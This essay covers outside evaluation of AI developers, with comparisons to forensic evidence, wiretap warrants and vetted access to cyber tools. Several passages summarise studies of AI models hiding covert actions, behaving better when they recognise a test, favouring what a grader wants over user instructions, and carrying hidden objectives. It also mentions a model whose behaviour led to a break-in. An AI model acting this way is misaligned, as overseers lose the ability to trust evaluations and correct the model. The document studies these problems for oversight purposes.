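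Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by December 4 Apollo was also saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a conclusion.

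Access during development matters because testing only the finished model can miss problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants that access. But a model that a company uses internally for months can do damage before anyone tests the version for sale.

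None of these developers can dictate an evaluator's conclusions, but they can remove much of the evidence from the published report. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know that evidence is missing but cannot judge it for themselves.

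OpenAI has similar rights. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, it can request the removal of confidential material from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. Transluce accepted a stricter term that bars it from publishing any results about internal-only models, which effectively gives OpenAI a veto over those results. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. That is reasonable for a security flaw, but a deadline would prevent indefinite delay.

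| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed system | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Who repeats the tests | Nobody, as a rule | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody, under the published terms |
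| Who receives the findings | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation in full, and the public with redactions |

These evaluators seem willing to disagree with the companies that invite them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Gujarat's old auditors had little reason to publish such unwelcome findings. Still, Anthropic chose to invite METR, and a company with more to hide could choose not to invite anyone.

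### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators rely on employees who are willing to talk to them, which is partly why OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, drew so much attention. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the dismissals on October 2. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR while METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

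OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" in an October 9 statement carried in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said an internal investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," and did not describe what each person had done.

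The researchers gave a longer account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had made every effort to follow those in place at the time. Korbak said separately that communicating with METR was part of the job, and that OpenAI had objected to how it was done. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to human monitors. According to the letter, Balesni checked in with managers and took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

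In Wang's case, according to the letter, an executive had given Wang access to the executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove that access when Wang asked. Wang later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. The three also denied leaking a story to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

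The accounts conflict on whether clear written policies existed when the researchers shared the information, which documents could largely settle. OpenAI holds most of those documents, and it also ran the investigation and chose the penalty. The researchers have jobs and reputations to defend, so their word doesn't settle it either. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) presents the dismissals as proof that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is not neutral, and the dismissals don't prove misconduct by OpenAI. But if OpenAI is right, a finding by an outside investigator would have supported its case better than its own statement.

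The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise of employee-like access for evaluators and to set out how staff may work with them. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify narrower access. The access it granted in November was narrower than promised, but OpenAI may have had other reasons, including ordinary concern about secrets. Whatever the reasons, employees who are unsure whether they could be fired for talking frankly with an evaluator may well keep quiet.

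### How courts decide which science to trust

An independent evaluator with a poor method can still get the answer wrong. Courts have had this problem with expert witnesses for at least a century, and the polygraph is a good example of how people come to trust a weak method.

In 1921 John Larson, a police officer and physiology student in California, used his version of the lie detector to investigate a theft in a boarding house that housed 90 women. Issues in Science and Technology recounts that one woman's blood pressure dropped sharply during questioning, and that she confessed after several more days of interrogation. Newspapers loved the story, and Larson's police chief hoped the machine would make a distrusted department look scientific. But one confession doesn't show how often the test wrongly implicates innocent people, and days of interrogation can produce a confession without any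 machine.

The court excluded James Frye's polygraph result because scientists in the relevant field did not generally accept the technique. This standard is easy to apply, but it is hard to decide whose acceptance counts. If the relevant field consists of people who earn their living from a technique, they will usually accept it. A sound new method may also have to wait years for general acceptance.

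The US Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* in 1993. Two families claimed that a morning sickness drug had caused their children's birth defects, and their experts relied partly on unpublished reanalyses of earlier studies. The Court told trial judges to examine the reliability of an expert's method themselves. It suggested asking whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, and whether standards govern its use. General acceptance in the field, which had been the test under Frye, became one consideration among several. Most states now follow something like Daubert, but a few large ones, including California and New York, still use versions of Frye.

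Knowing a test's error rate can change how useful it seems. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, imagined a polygraph screening of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. Even a test more accurate than the evidence supported, if set to catch eight of the spies, would wrongly flag 1,598 loyal employees. Nearly all the alarms would be false because so few employees are spies, the same low base rate problem as in the earlier filter example. Congress banned most private employers from using the polygraph in 1988, but federal agencies still use it for security screening.

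### A century of fingerprints without an error rate

American courts accepted fingerprint evidence more readily than the polygraph. They have admitted it since 1911, but nobody measured examiners' accuracy on a large scale until a century later. In *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), the National Research Council concluded that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific person consistently and with high certainty. The Council also recommended removing crime laboratories from the control of police and prosecutors. This would have separated the people who test evidence from those who want a conviction, but most laboratories remained under the same control as before.

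Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) then published the study that fingerprinting had lacked, *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions*. They recruited 169 examiners and gave each about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Each pair had a print of the kind found at crime scenes and a clean one taken from a known finger. Only the researchers knew which pairs matched. To make the test hard, they searched a large database for similar-looking prints from different people.

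Examiners declared six false matches, about 0.1% of the comparisons in which a false match was possible. They missed 7.5% of true matches, and 85% of examiners missed at least one. This pattern fits Blackstone's preference for letting the guilty escape over punishing the innocent. However, the examiners were volunteers who knew they were taking part in a study, and may have been more careful than in routine casework.

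In 2016 a panel of President Obama's science advisers reviewed methods of comparing patterns, including fingerprints, bite marks and marks on bullets. It accepted fingerprint comparison as valid, but wanted jurors to hear the error rates. Allowing for chance, it calculated that the false-match rate could be as high as one in 306 based on the 2011 study, and one in 18 based on a smaller study from Miami. It found that bite-mark analysis was far from meeting scientific standards. The Justice Department declined to adopt the panel's recommendations on what courts should admit.

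A second opinion helps if it is independent. In the 2011 study, no two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner working blind would have caught all six. In its best-known error, the FBI in 2004 matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Other examiners who knew of the match confirmed it, and so did an expert appointed by the court. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police traced the print to someone else.

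### When a machine is the witness

American rules let a lawyer offer an AI program's output as evidence without calling an expert to explain the method. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this gap by holding machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard that applies to a human expert. The party offering the evidence would have to show that it rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule would exempt simple scientific instruments.

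The federal judiciary's rules committee published the draft in August 2025, over the Justice Department's opposition, and took public comments until February 16, 2026. Some critics worried that the rule would encourage lawyers to do without experts. If the draft survives comment, it still needs approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress can block it, so on the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027. English courts take the opposite approach and presume that a computer is working properly unless someone produces evidence to the contrary. That presumption helped convict hundreds of innocent sub-postmasters in the Horizon scandal.

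### Asking the same questions of AI evaluations

Daubert's questions suit AI evaluations fairly well, but for many evaluations the one about error rates would be hard to answer. A benchmark score shows how a model did on a test, not how often the test passes a dangerous model or fails a safe one. To measure those error rates, researchers need models whose faults they already know, just as Ulery and colleagues needed fingerprints whose owners they knew.

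In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions and had no access to its parameters or training data, failed. Four teams and one model are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the result supports evaluators who say that limited access makes them miss problems.

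A single error rate can also hide large differences between groups. Issues in Science and Technology describes US government tests of nearly 200 facial recognition algorithms, in which false matches were a hundred times more common for images of West African men than for those of Eastern European men. Similarly, a misuse filter with a low overall error rate may still often wrongly flag penetration testers.

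Confidence that a result is repeatable depends partly on the number of tests. Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated networks in six of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Showing that a harmful behaviour is rare takes even more tests. If an evaluator runs 300 tests and never sees a model sabotage its work, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million tasks would include about 10,000 acts of sabotage. The 1% figure also assumes that the tests resemble real work.

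An evaluator's results also depend on how it analyzes the data. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR published that range, which is good practice because readers who see only an evaluator's preferred number can't tell how much it depends on the evaluator's choices.

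Readers also need to know how an evaluation was done and under what conditions. Transluce plans to document what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, using a standard written by a forum of AI evaluators. In court, the opposing lawyer would also question the expert, looking for tests the expert didn't run. An AI evaluation rarely has an opponent with both the skill and the access to do that. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report came close, because METR could see a private version of the report and other unpublished data. A developer could go further by paying a second team to attack the first team's conclusions.

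### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a fingerprint, an AI model may detect that it is being evaluated and behave differently. The factories in Gujarat knew their audit dates in advance, so they could similarly run their pollution controls on those days and turn them off afterwards. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory tests and reduce their emissions only during those tests.

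Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Those models are now more than a year old, and a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it.

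Other work suggests that models do behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from their users. In one model, covert actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers reduced this awareness, covert actions became more common. Some of the improvement was therefore probably due to the models' awareness of being tested.

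Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports a later finding from the two organisations' joint work, that models can increasingly favour what they think a grader wants over the user's instructions as training with rewards continues. Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic or by studying records of real use. Apollo plans to study such records at OpenAI, partly to find out whether models have tried to subvert controls during the company's internal work. Real use involves no examiner for a model to please, but the records only reveal misbehaviour that a person or an automated system detects.

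### Should the tests be secret?

The main argument for secret tests is that nobody can train a model to pass a test they have never seen. Once a test is public, its questions end up in training data, sometimes by accident. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote new questions to match a popular test of school mathematics. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new questions than on the originals, though the strongest models showed little or no drop. Secrecy also discourages cheating elsewhere, which is why the back-checks in Gujarat were unannounced. Another reason to keep safety tests secret is that their questions may describe how to carry out an attack.

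However, outsiders cannot find mistakes in a test they cannot read. Gema and colleagues (2024) checked MMLU, a widely used public exam for AI models, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. Developers had been quoting MMLU scores for years. If the exam had been secret, those errors might still be undiscovered. The same worry applies to the classified benchmark that the US government uses to decide which models to review. A developer that fails a secret test has trouble showing that the test was wrong, and the public cannot tell whether the examiner was lenient with a favoured company.

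Keeping test questions secret may also achieve less than it appears to. A model can recognise that it is being tested without having seen the questions before. And when an evaluator runs its tests on a developer's servers, the developer can usually read them, so they may be secret only the first time they are used.

An evaluator can get most of the benefit of secrecy, and avoid most of the harm, by hiding only its current test questions. It can publish its method, scoring rules and error rates, release old questions once it has replaced them, and let an independent reviewer inspect the current ones in confidence. For the twelve-person firm, the error rates would be the useful part. The developer could tell the firm how often the filter wrongly flags penetration testers without revealing any test questions.

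## Permission before use: warrants and vetted access

A penetration testing firm needs permission in advance to write an exploit for a hospital, and knowing how often a filter wrongly flags such firms doesn't help it do that work. Police also need permission before they listen to a suspect's calls. American wiretap law is a useful comparison because it requires investigators to justify much more than their suspicion.

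### How agents get permission to tap a phone

Suppose federal agents now suspect the bookkeeper of laundering money for a drug ring and want to tap her phone. A senior Justice Department official has to authorise the application before it goes to a judge. Courts can apply this rule strictly. In *United States v. Giordano* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled out wiretap evidence because the Attorney General's executive assistant had approved the application. Only the Attorney General or a specially designated assistant attorney general could do so then.

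The agents then apply to a judge in writing and under oath. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, they need probable cause to believe that the bookkeeper is committing one of a list of serious crimes, that a tap will pick up conversations about it, and that the phone is hers or is being used for the crime. They must describe the phone, the crime and the type of conversation they expect to hear. In *United States v. Focarile* (1972), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland treated these requirements as a way to prevent general, exploratory searches.

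The agents also have to explain why ordinary methods aren't enough. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Surveillance Title III Affidavits* calls for a detailed discussion of methods that have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. The agents might write that bank records show the money moving but not who sends it, and that the ring would kill an informant. They must also list any earlier applications they know of that involved the same people or phones, which makes it harder to try one judge after another.

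The judge hears only from the government, since warning the bookkeeper would defeat the purpose of the tap. The judge can ask for more evidence, and can approve the request, change it or refuse it. An order lasts up to 30 days and ends sooner if the agents get what they need. They have to keep interception of irrelevant calls to a minimum, so they should stop listening when the bookkeeper phones her doctor. The judge can require progress reports but doesn't have to. To get an extension, the agents must apply again and either report their results or explain why they have none. The bookkeeper is normally told about the tap within 90 days of its end. If prosecutors charge her, she can ask the court to exclude evidence from an unlawful tap.

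Extensions can keep a wiretap running well past the 30-day limit, so the limit achieves little unless somebody reads the renewals carefully. According to the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, judges granted 1,242 extensions that year, and one California order was extended ten times and ran for 330 days.

Britain requires two people to approve most interception warrants. A government minister must first decide that the interception is necessary and proportionate. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must then approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. In urgent cases the warrant can take effect first, and the commissioner decides within three working days whether to approve it. The minister answers to Parliament for the decision, while the judge has no stake in the investigation. The risk is that each relies on the other to have read the application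 closely.

### What near-total approval can mean

American judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, down from 2,297 the year before, according to the U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026). That summary gives no number for applications that judges refused or changed. Federal law requires the U.S. Courts to publish how many orders judges grant and deny, but not how many they modify. An older table, the U.S. Courts' *Authorized Intercepts Granted Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. § 2519*, shows that judges authorised all but eight of 30,694 requests from 2005 to 2015.

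The British figures come from IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), and those for the secret American court that approves foreign-intelligence surveillance come from the U.S. Department of Justice (2026).

| Applications | Number | Not approved | Changed or sent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wiretaps, 2005–2015 | 30,694 | 8 | No published total |
| UK interception warrants, 2024 | 3,059 | 1 | No separate total |
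| UK communications data, 2024 | 320,539 | 65 | 29,129 |
| US foreign-intelligence drafts, 2025 | 257 | 3 | 82 changed, 15 refused in part |

The numbers in the third column could mean that judges rubber-stamp whatever they receive, as critics conclude, or that applicants know what judges will accept and don't bother with anything weaker. Wiretap applicants have good reason to be selective, because a senior official has to put their name to the application and the average tap in 2025 cost $92,963.

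The last column suggests that refusals are a poor measure of how much reviewers do. British officials who rule on applications for communications data, such as who called whom and when, rejected only 0.02% but sent back 9% for more work. Across the warrants that judges review, IPCO counted 13 refusals and 93 cases in which a commissioner asked for clarification. Most of those 93 applications went through after the applicant supplied enough information or revised the request.

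The foreign-intelligence court's final approval rate reveals very little about how strict it is. In 2025, the court approved essentially all of the government's 254 final applications and changed the orders in only eight. But the government submits drafts at least a week earlier, and the court changed or refused, at least in part, 39% of those drafts. Counting changes is also an imperfect measure, because correcting a date and halving the list of targets each count as one change.

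Ordinary search warrants look worse. *Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) examined how judges in Utah handled applications. UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026) calls it the largest quantitative analysis of warrants to date. Judges eventually approved 98% of applications, and over 93% on first submission. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one application in ten within 60 seconds of opening it. After allowing for length and complexity, de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges had probably not read many of the approved warrants carefully, or in full. Utah's judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the study contained some inaccuracies. Even so, the timings are much stronger evidence of weak review than the approval rate. Careful applicants could account for a high approval rate, but a judge would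 still need more than a minute to read a long application.

Careful review of a warrant application can still miss a false statement. The warrant for Breonna Taylor's home in Louisville, where police shot and killed her in 2020, cited a postal inspector's confirmation that a suspect was receiving parcels there. No inspector had confirmed it, and a detective later pleaded guilty to conspiring to falsify the application. A phone call to the inspector would have exposed the false claim, which could not be detected by rereading the application.

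Better data could show whether a high approval rate reflects weak review or careful applicants. Courts could publish the drafts they send back, with their reasons. They could also assign applications to judges at random and compare the results. Suppose a lenient judge approves 990 of 1,000 search warrants, and police find evidence in 614 of the searches. A strict judge approves 850 of a similar 1,000, and police find evidence in 600. The lenient judge's 140 extra approvals led to only about 14 successful searches, a 10% success rate, compared with 71% for the strict judge's approvals. The strict judge was evidently refusing the right applications. If the extra searches had succeeded about as often as the others, the lenient judge's approvals would look much more reasonable.

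Current wiretap records can't support this kind of comparison. Prosecutors had supplied no data on 329 of the wiretaps that judges reported for 2025, in some cases because they feared exposing a live investigation. The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder notes that prosecutors and judges have criticised the annual wiretap report as outdated and incomplete, but that it is the only regularly published account. An AI developer could easily keep better records of its own access decisions, including how long each review took.

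### Who is asking

Vetted access addresses cases where a filter can't tell from the request alone whether the user means harm. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, but so might someone who wants to help a virus evade immunity. Either can claim in the chat to be a vaccine researcher, so Wybitul proposes relying on facts that are harder to fake, such as a verified identity or a biosafety certificate.

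Under this proposal, experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof each category requires. When the model's answer falls into one of these categories, the system checks the user's credentials. Depending on the risk, it can answer, answer with closer logging, or refuse and tell the user which check to complete. This also hinders attackers who break a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, because they would need credentials for the sensitive ones. Wybitul estimates that a basic identity check costs under $2 per user, and that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only about 0.85% of queries.

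Wybitul argues that if a developer asks for verification only on requests it would otherwise refuse, honest users can gain but not lose. That is true as long as the developer doesn't start refusing more kinds of requests. But a developer with a vetting programme may feel freer to do so, since it can tell anyone it blocks to apply for access.

Good vetting also makes a filter's flag weaker evidence of misuse. In the earlier example, one request in 10,000 was malicious, and a flag raised the chance of misuse to 0.94%. If only one request in 100,000 from vetted users is malicious, the same flag raises the chance to just under 0.1%, which is too low to justify even asking the user a question under the earlier assumptions. However, criminals have more reason than most people to apply for a model that writes exploits, so applicants could easily be a riskier group than the general public before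 any checks. A developer therefore can't assume that vetted users are safe.

### The programmes on offer in 2026

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme started as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak. Individuals and organisations can apply. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* states that reviewers may ask about the organisation and its security skills, the defensive work it plans, the account it will use and evidence that it is trustworthy. Approval isn't automatic, and OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Considering wider benefit is a sensible way to ration scarce access, but it has little to do with the applicant's honesty and favours a large software company over a firm with a few hospitals as clients.

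OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* shows the difference approval makes, using the example of a request to write and document an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. For an ordinary user, the system flags the request, or the model declines and offers defensive help such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. It also directs the user to the Trusted Access programme.

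Approved users get fewer refusals, although IT Brief New Zealand reports that safeguards still apply to requests that could support real-world harm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* describes an even more permissive model, which OpenAI offered in a limited preview to a smaller group of partners with stronger verification. Because anyone who steals an approved account also gets its permissions, individuals who use the most permissive models must turn on extra account security. Organisations can instead attest that their logins resist phishing. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, approved users turn on reduced refusals for a particular request, so their other work can keep the standard safeguards.

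OpenAI announced a special access programme alongside GPT-5 in August 2025 that would give vetted institutions in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version of the model.

Anthropic picked Project Glasswing's first members itself, but its Cyber Verification Program takes applications from security professionals when its public filters would block their legitimate work, such as penetration testing. Applying suits the twelve-person firm better, since Anthropic is unlikely to invite a company it has never heard of.

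OpenAI meant its programme to reach far more users than Glasswing. Results such as Mozilla's repairs to Firefox show that the capability is valuable to defenders, but they do not show that the checks keep criminals out. To show that, the companies would need to publish how many applicants they refuse, how many approved users they suspend and how often they confirm misuse.

### Borrowing from banks and laboratories

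Several proposals would make vetting more systematic. In biology, *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) adapts the "know your customer" rules that require banks to check who their clients are. A researcher would apply through a university, company or other institution, which would confirm the person's identity and vouch for the work. The developer would then screen the model's outputs and watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose. A vaccine researcher who produced sequences resembling flu proteins would pass a review, while someone who had claimed to study mitochondria would face harder questions about the same output. Developers would share lists of users they had removed, and an institution that kept vouching for bad users could itself lose access.

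Making institutions responsible gives them a reason to check properly, but it leaves out anyone without an institution. Feldman and colleagues would let universities sponsor outsiders, which might work for a visiting scholar. The twelve-person firm has no obvious sponsor, and although its clients could vouch for it, a criminal group could invent clients. A shared exclusion list would spread one developer's mistake to all the others, and Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to whoever runs the system. They also accept that a hostile state could set up a front institution and that a trusted insider might go undetected.

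In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, Carter and Butchello (2026) sort biological tools into four risk levels, with stricter checks for riskier tools. Anyone could download tools at the first level. To download a tool at the second, a user would need an identifiable affiliation, such as a university email address. The third level would also require stronger proof of identity, perhaps through a video call, and a reason for using the tool. At the fourth, reviewers would check a specific project, for example by looking at a grant or phoning a colleague. Users who accessed a tool through the developer's servers would face the checks for the next level down, because the developer could monitor them and withdraw access.

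Those lighter checks for supervised use seem right, and they would suit a cybersecurity model too. But the framework is based on interviews and a workshop, not on a trial of whether the checks stop anyone. Interviewees also worried about fairness, and Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One interviewee wanted a person, rather than an automated check, to assess what applicants provide.

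Feldman and colleagues call bank compliance a "proven model," which overstates what we know. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. That is hardly proof of success, though it doesn't show total failure, because bank checks may deter some launderers whom the figure doesn't count.

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman ran a more direct test. They posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies for clients, asking for a company whose owner nobody could trace. International standards require these firms to identify their customers. Nearly half of the replies contained no request for proper identification, and 22% contained no request for any identification.

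Banks' customer checks also shut out honest people. In a 2017 World Bank survey, about a fifth of adults without a bank account said they lacked the documents to open one. Banks sometimes drop whole groups of customers because checking each one costs too much. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many small money-transfer companies, including one that Somali families relied on to receive money from relatives abroad. An AI developer could similarly decide that small security firms aren't worth vetting.

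Developers could test their vetting by sending in fake applicants. In 2007, US government investigators set up a fake company with little more than a post office box and obtained a licence to buy radioactive material within 28 days. When they tried again with three fake companies several years later, they got one licence. Three attempts are too few to show how much the system had improved, but each licence exposed a specific gap that the regulator could fix. A developer could hire an outside team to pose as a twelve-person security firm. It should also send in some honest but unusual applicants, because a reviewer could catch every fake by rejecting all unfamiliar applicants.

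### The firm's application, written like a warrant

Suppose the firm wants to use the restricted model to test one hospital's patient-records system. The table sets out the firm's application under the headings of a wiretap request, next to the information OpenAI lists for its programme. OpenAI may ask for more during a review.

| Heading | The firm's answer | OpenAI's published list |
|---|---|---|
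| Applicant and authority | The head of testing applies for four named staff, and a director signs | Organisation, account and proof of identity or trust |
| Grounds | A contract in which the hospital authorises the test | Security skills and intended defensive work |
| Particular target | Exploits for the records system, at listed network addresses | Not listed |
| Why other methods won't do | The public model refused, and the hospital has twice postponed a repair that a scanner recommended | Not listed |
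| Limits on irrelevant intrusion | Testers stop once they have shown they can get in, and copy no patient records | Not listed |
| Time limit | January 11 to February 5, 2027 | Not listed |
| Earlier applications | Another developer refused the firm in October because it had no audited accounts | Not listed |
| Report afterwards | A list of exploits written, with the hospital's confirmation that it received them | Not listed |

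The comparison with a wiretap warrant is imperfect because a wiretap intrudes on someone who hasn't agreed to it, whereas the hospital has invited the firm in. The contract therefore largely serves the purpose that probable cause serves in a warrant, and the developer can check it by phoning the hospital on a number it finds for itself. A form that asks only about general "workflows" gives the reviewer much less to verify and the developer nothing to compare with later use. If the application instead names one hospital and the firm's staff then ask for an exploit against a bank, the developer can easily spot the mismatch.

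A small firm might test a new client every week, so applying separately for each project would be a heavy burden. A reasonable compromise would be to vet the firm once a year and have it register each project in a few lines, without waiting for approval. The developer could then phone a random sample of clients. Urgent work would need a faster route, since a hospital under attack can't wait for a reviewer.

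A register of projects would be sensitive too. It would show which hospitals had untested systems and reveal the firm's client list to any developer that sells a competing scanner. An outside body could hold the register and tell the developer only whether a request matched an entry.

### Permission beforehand or sanctions afterwards

The developer could instead let anyone use the model without prior permission and punish those who misuse it. Society handles most activities this way. For example, nobody needs a permit to buy a kitchen knife, and the law punishes the few people who stab someone.

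In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell argued that rules imposed in advance work better than liability afterward when the people responsible couldn't pay for the harm they cause, or might never face a claim. Both conditions apply to criminal hackers. Suppose an intruder expects to make $500,000 from an attack, and police catch one such intruder in 20. A fine would have to exceed $10 million to make the attack unprofitable on average, and few intruders have that much. Banning the intruder's account would deter even less if the intruder could open another.

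Sanctions have the advantage of burdening only the people who break the rules, and they don't require a reviewer to predict what a stranger will do. Shavell noted that liability works better when people know much more about their own activities than a regulator does, as security firms and their clients do. Vetting is also expensive. If a developer spends $500 on each of 10,000 applicants and keeps out eight criminals, it has spent $625,000 per criminal, not counting the harm to honest firms it delayed or turned away. That might be worth spending on a model that can break into hospital computer systems, but it would not be for one that helps people write safer code.

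Institutions can combine permission before use with punishment afterward. Agents who wiretap need permission first, and can lose their evidence if they break its terms. Vetting also makes later punishment more credible, because the developer knows who the user is. If police could catch half of the intruders whose identity a developer had checked, the fine needed in the earlier example would fall from $10 million to $1 million. Much security work may therefore need only identity checks and later sanctions, with project-by-project registration reserved for working exploits.

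The case for prior permission also weakens over time. In AISI's tests, the best open-weight models were only months behind closed ones. Once anyone can download a model that writes the same exploits, the developer should relax its checks, because they then mainly inconvenience honest firms. Laws against hacking would still apply, whichever model the intruder used.

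## Notice, reasons and a chance to answer

If the developer refuses the twelve-person firm's application, it can send a one-line rejection or explain the problem and let the firm respond. Suppose the reviewer phoned the hospital named in the application, and the person who answered had never heard of the firm. The firm may have invented the contract, or the reviewer may have reached a receptionist who didn't know about a test the IT department had arranged. An honest firm could clear this up in a day if the developer told it what the problem was.

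Due process means the steps, such as notice and a hearing, that an authority must take before or soon after it deprives someone of something. A hearing can involve witnesses and lawyers, but an exchange of letters is often enough.

### What a hearing is for

The person facing a decision usually knows things the authority doesn't, so hearing from them catches errors. In 1951 the US Supreme Court considered the case of a refugee charity that the attorney general had put on a list of communist groups without first hearing from it. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that nobody had found a better way to reach the truth than to tell people the case against them and let them answer it.

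A hearing also treats people as more than objects of a decision. In the 1970s a Chicago principal saw a pupil, Jarius Piphus, with what looked like a marijuana cigarette, and suspended him without a proper hearing. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that Piphus could recover a token sum of up to one dollar even if he had deserved the suspension. The ruling means that denying someone a hearing is a wrong in itself.

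### The three factors

Hearings take time and money, and American courts mostly use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure is enough. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 officials told him by letter that he seemed able to work, gave their reasons and invited more evidence. He disputed their account in writing, and they stopped the payments. He could have a hearing with witnesses only after the payments stopped, and he argued that it should have come first.

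The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

1. The private interest, meaning how much the person stands to lose, including while waiting for a later hearing.
2. The risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much additional procedure would reduce it.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and delay of additional procedure.

Eldridge lost. The Court noted that disability benefits, unlike welfare payments, did not depend on financial need, and that he would receive the missed benefits if he won later. It also thought that a live hearing would correct less in these cases, most of which were decided on doctors' reports, than in disputes about a witness's honesty. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that the Eldridges had meanwhile lost their home and furniture and the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

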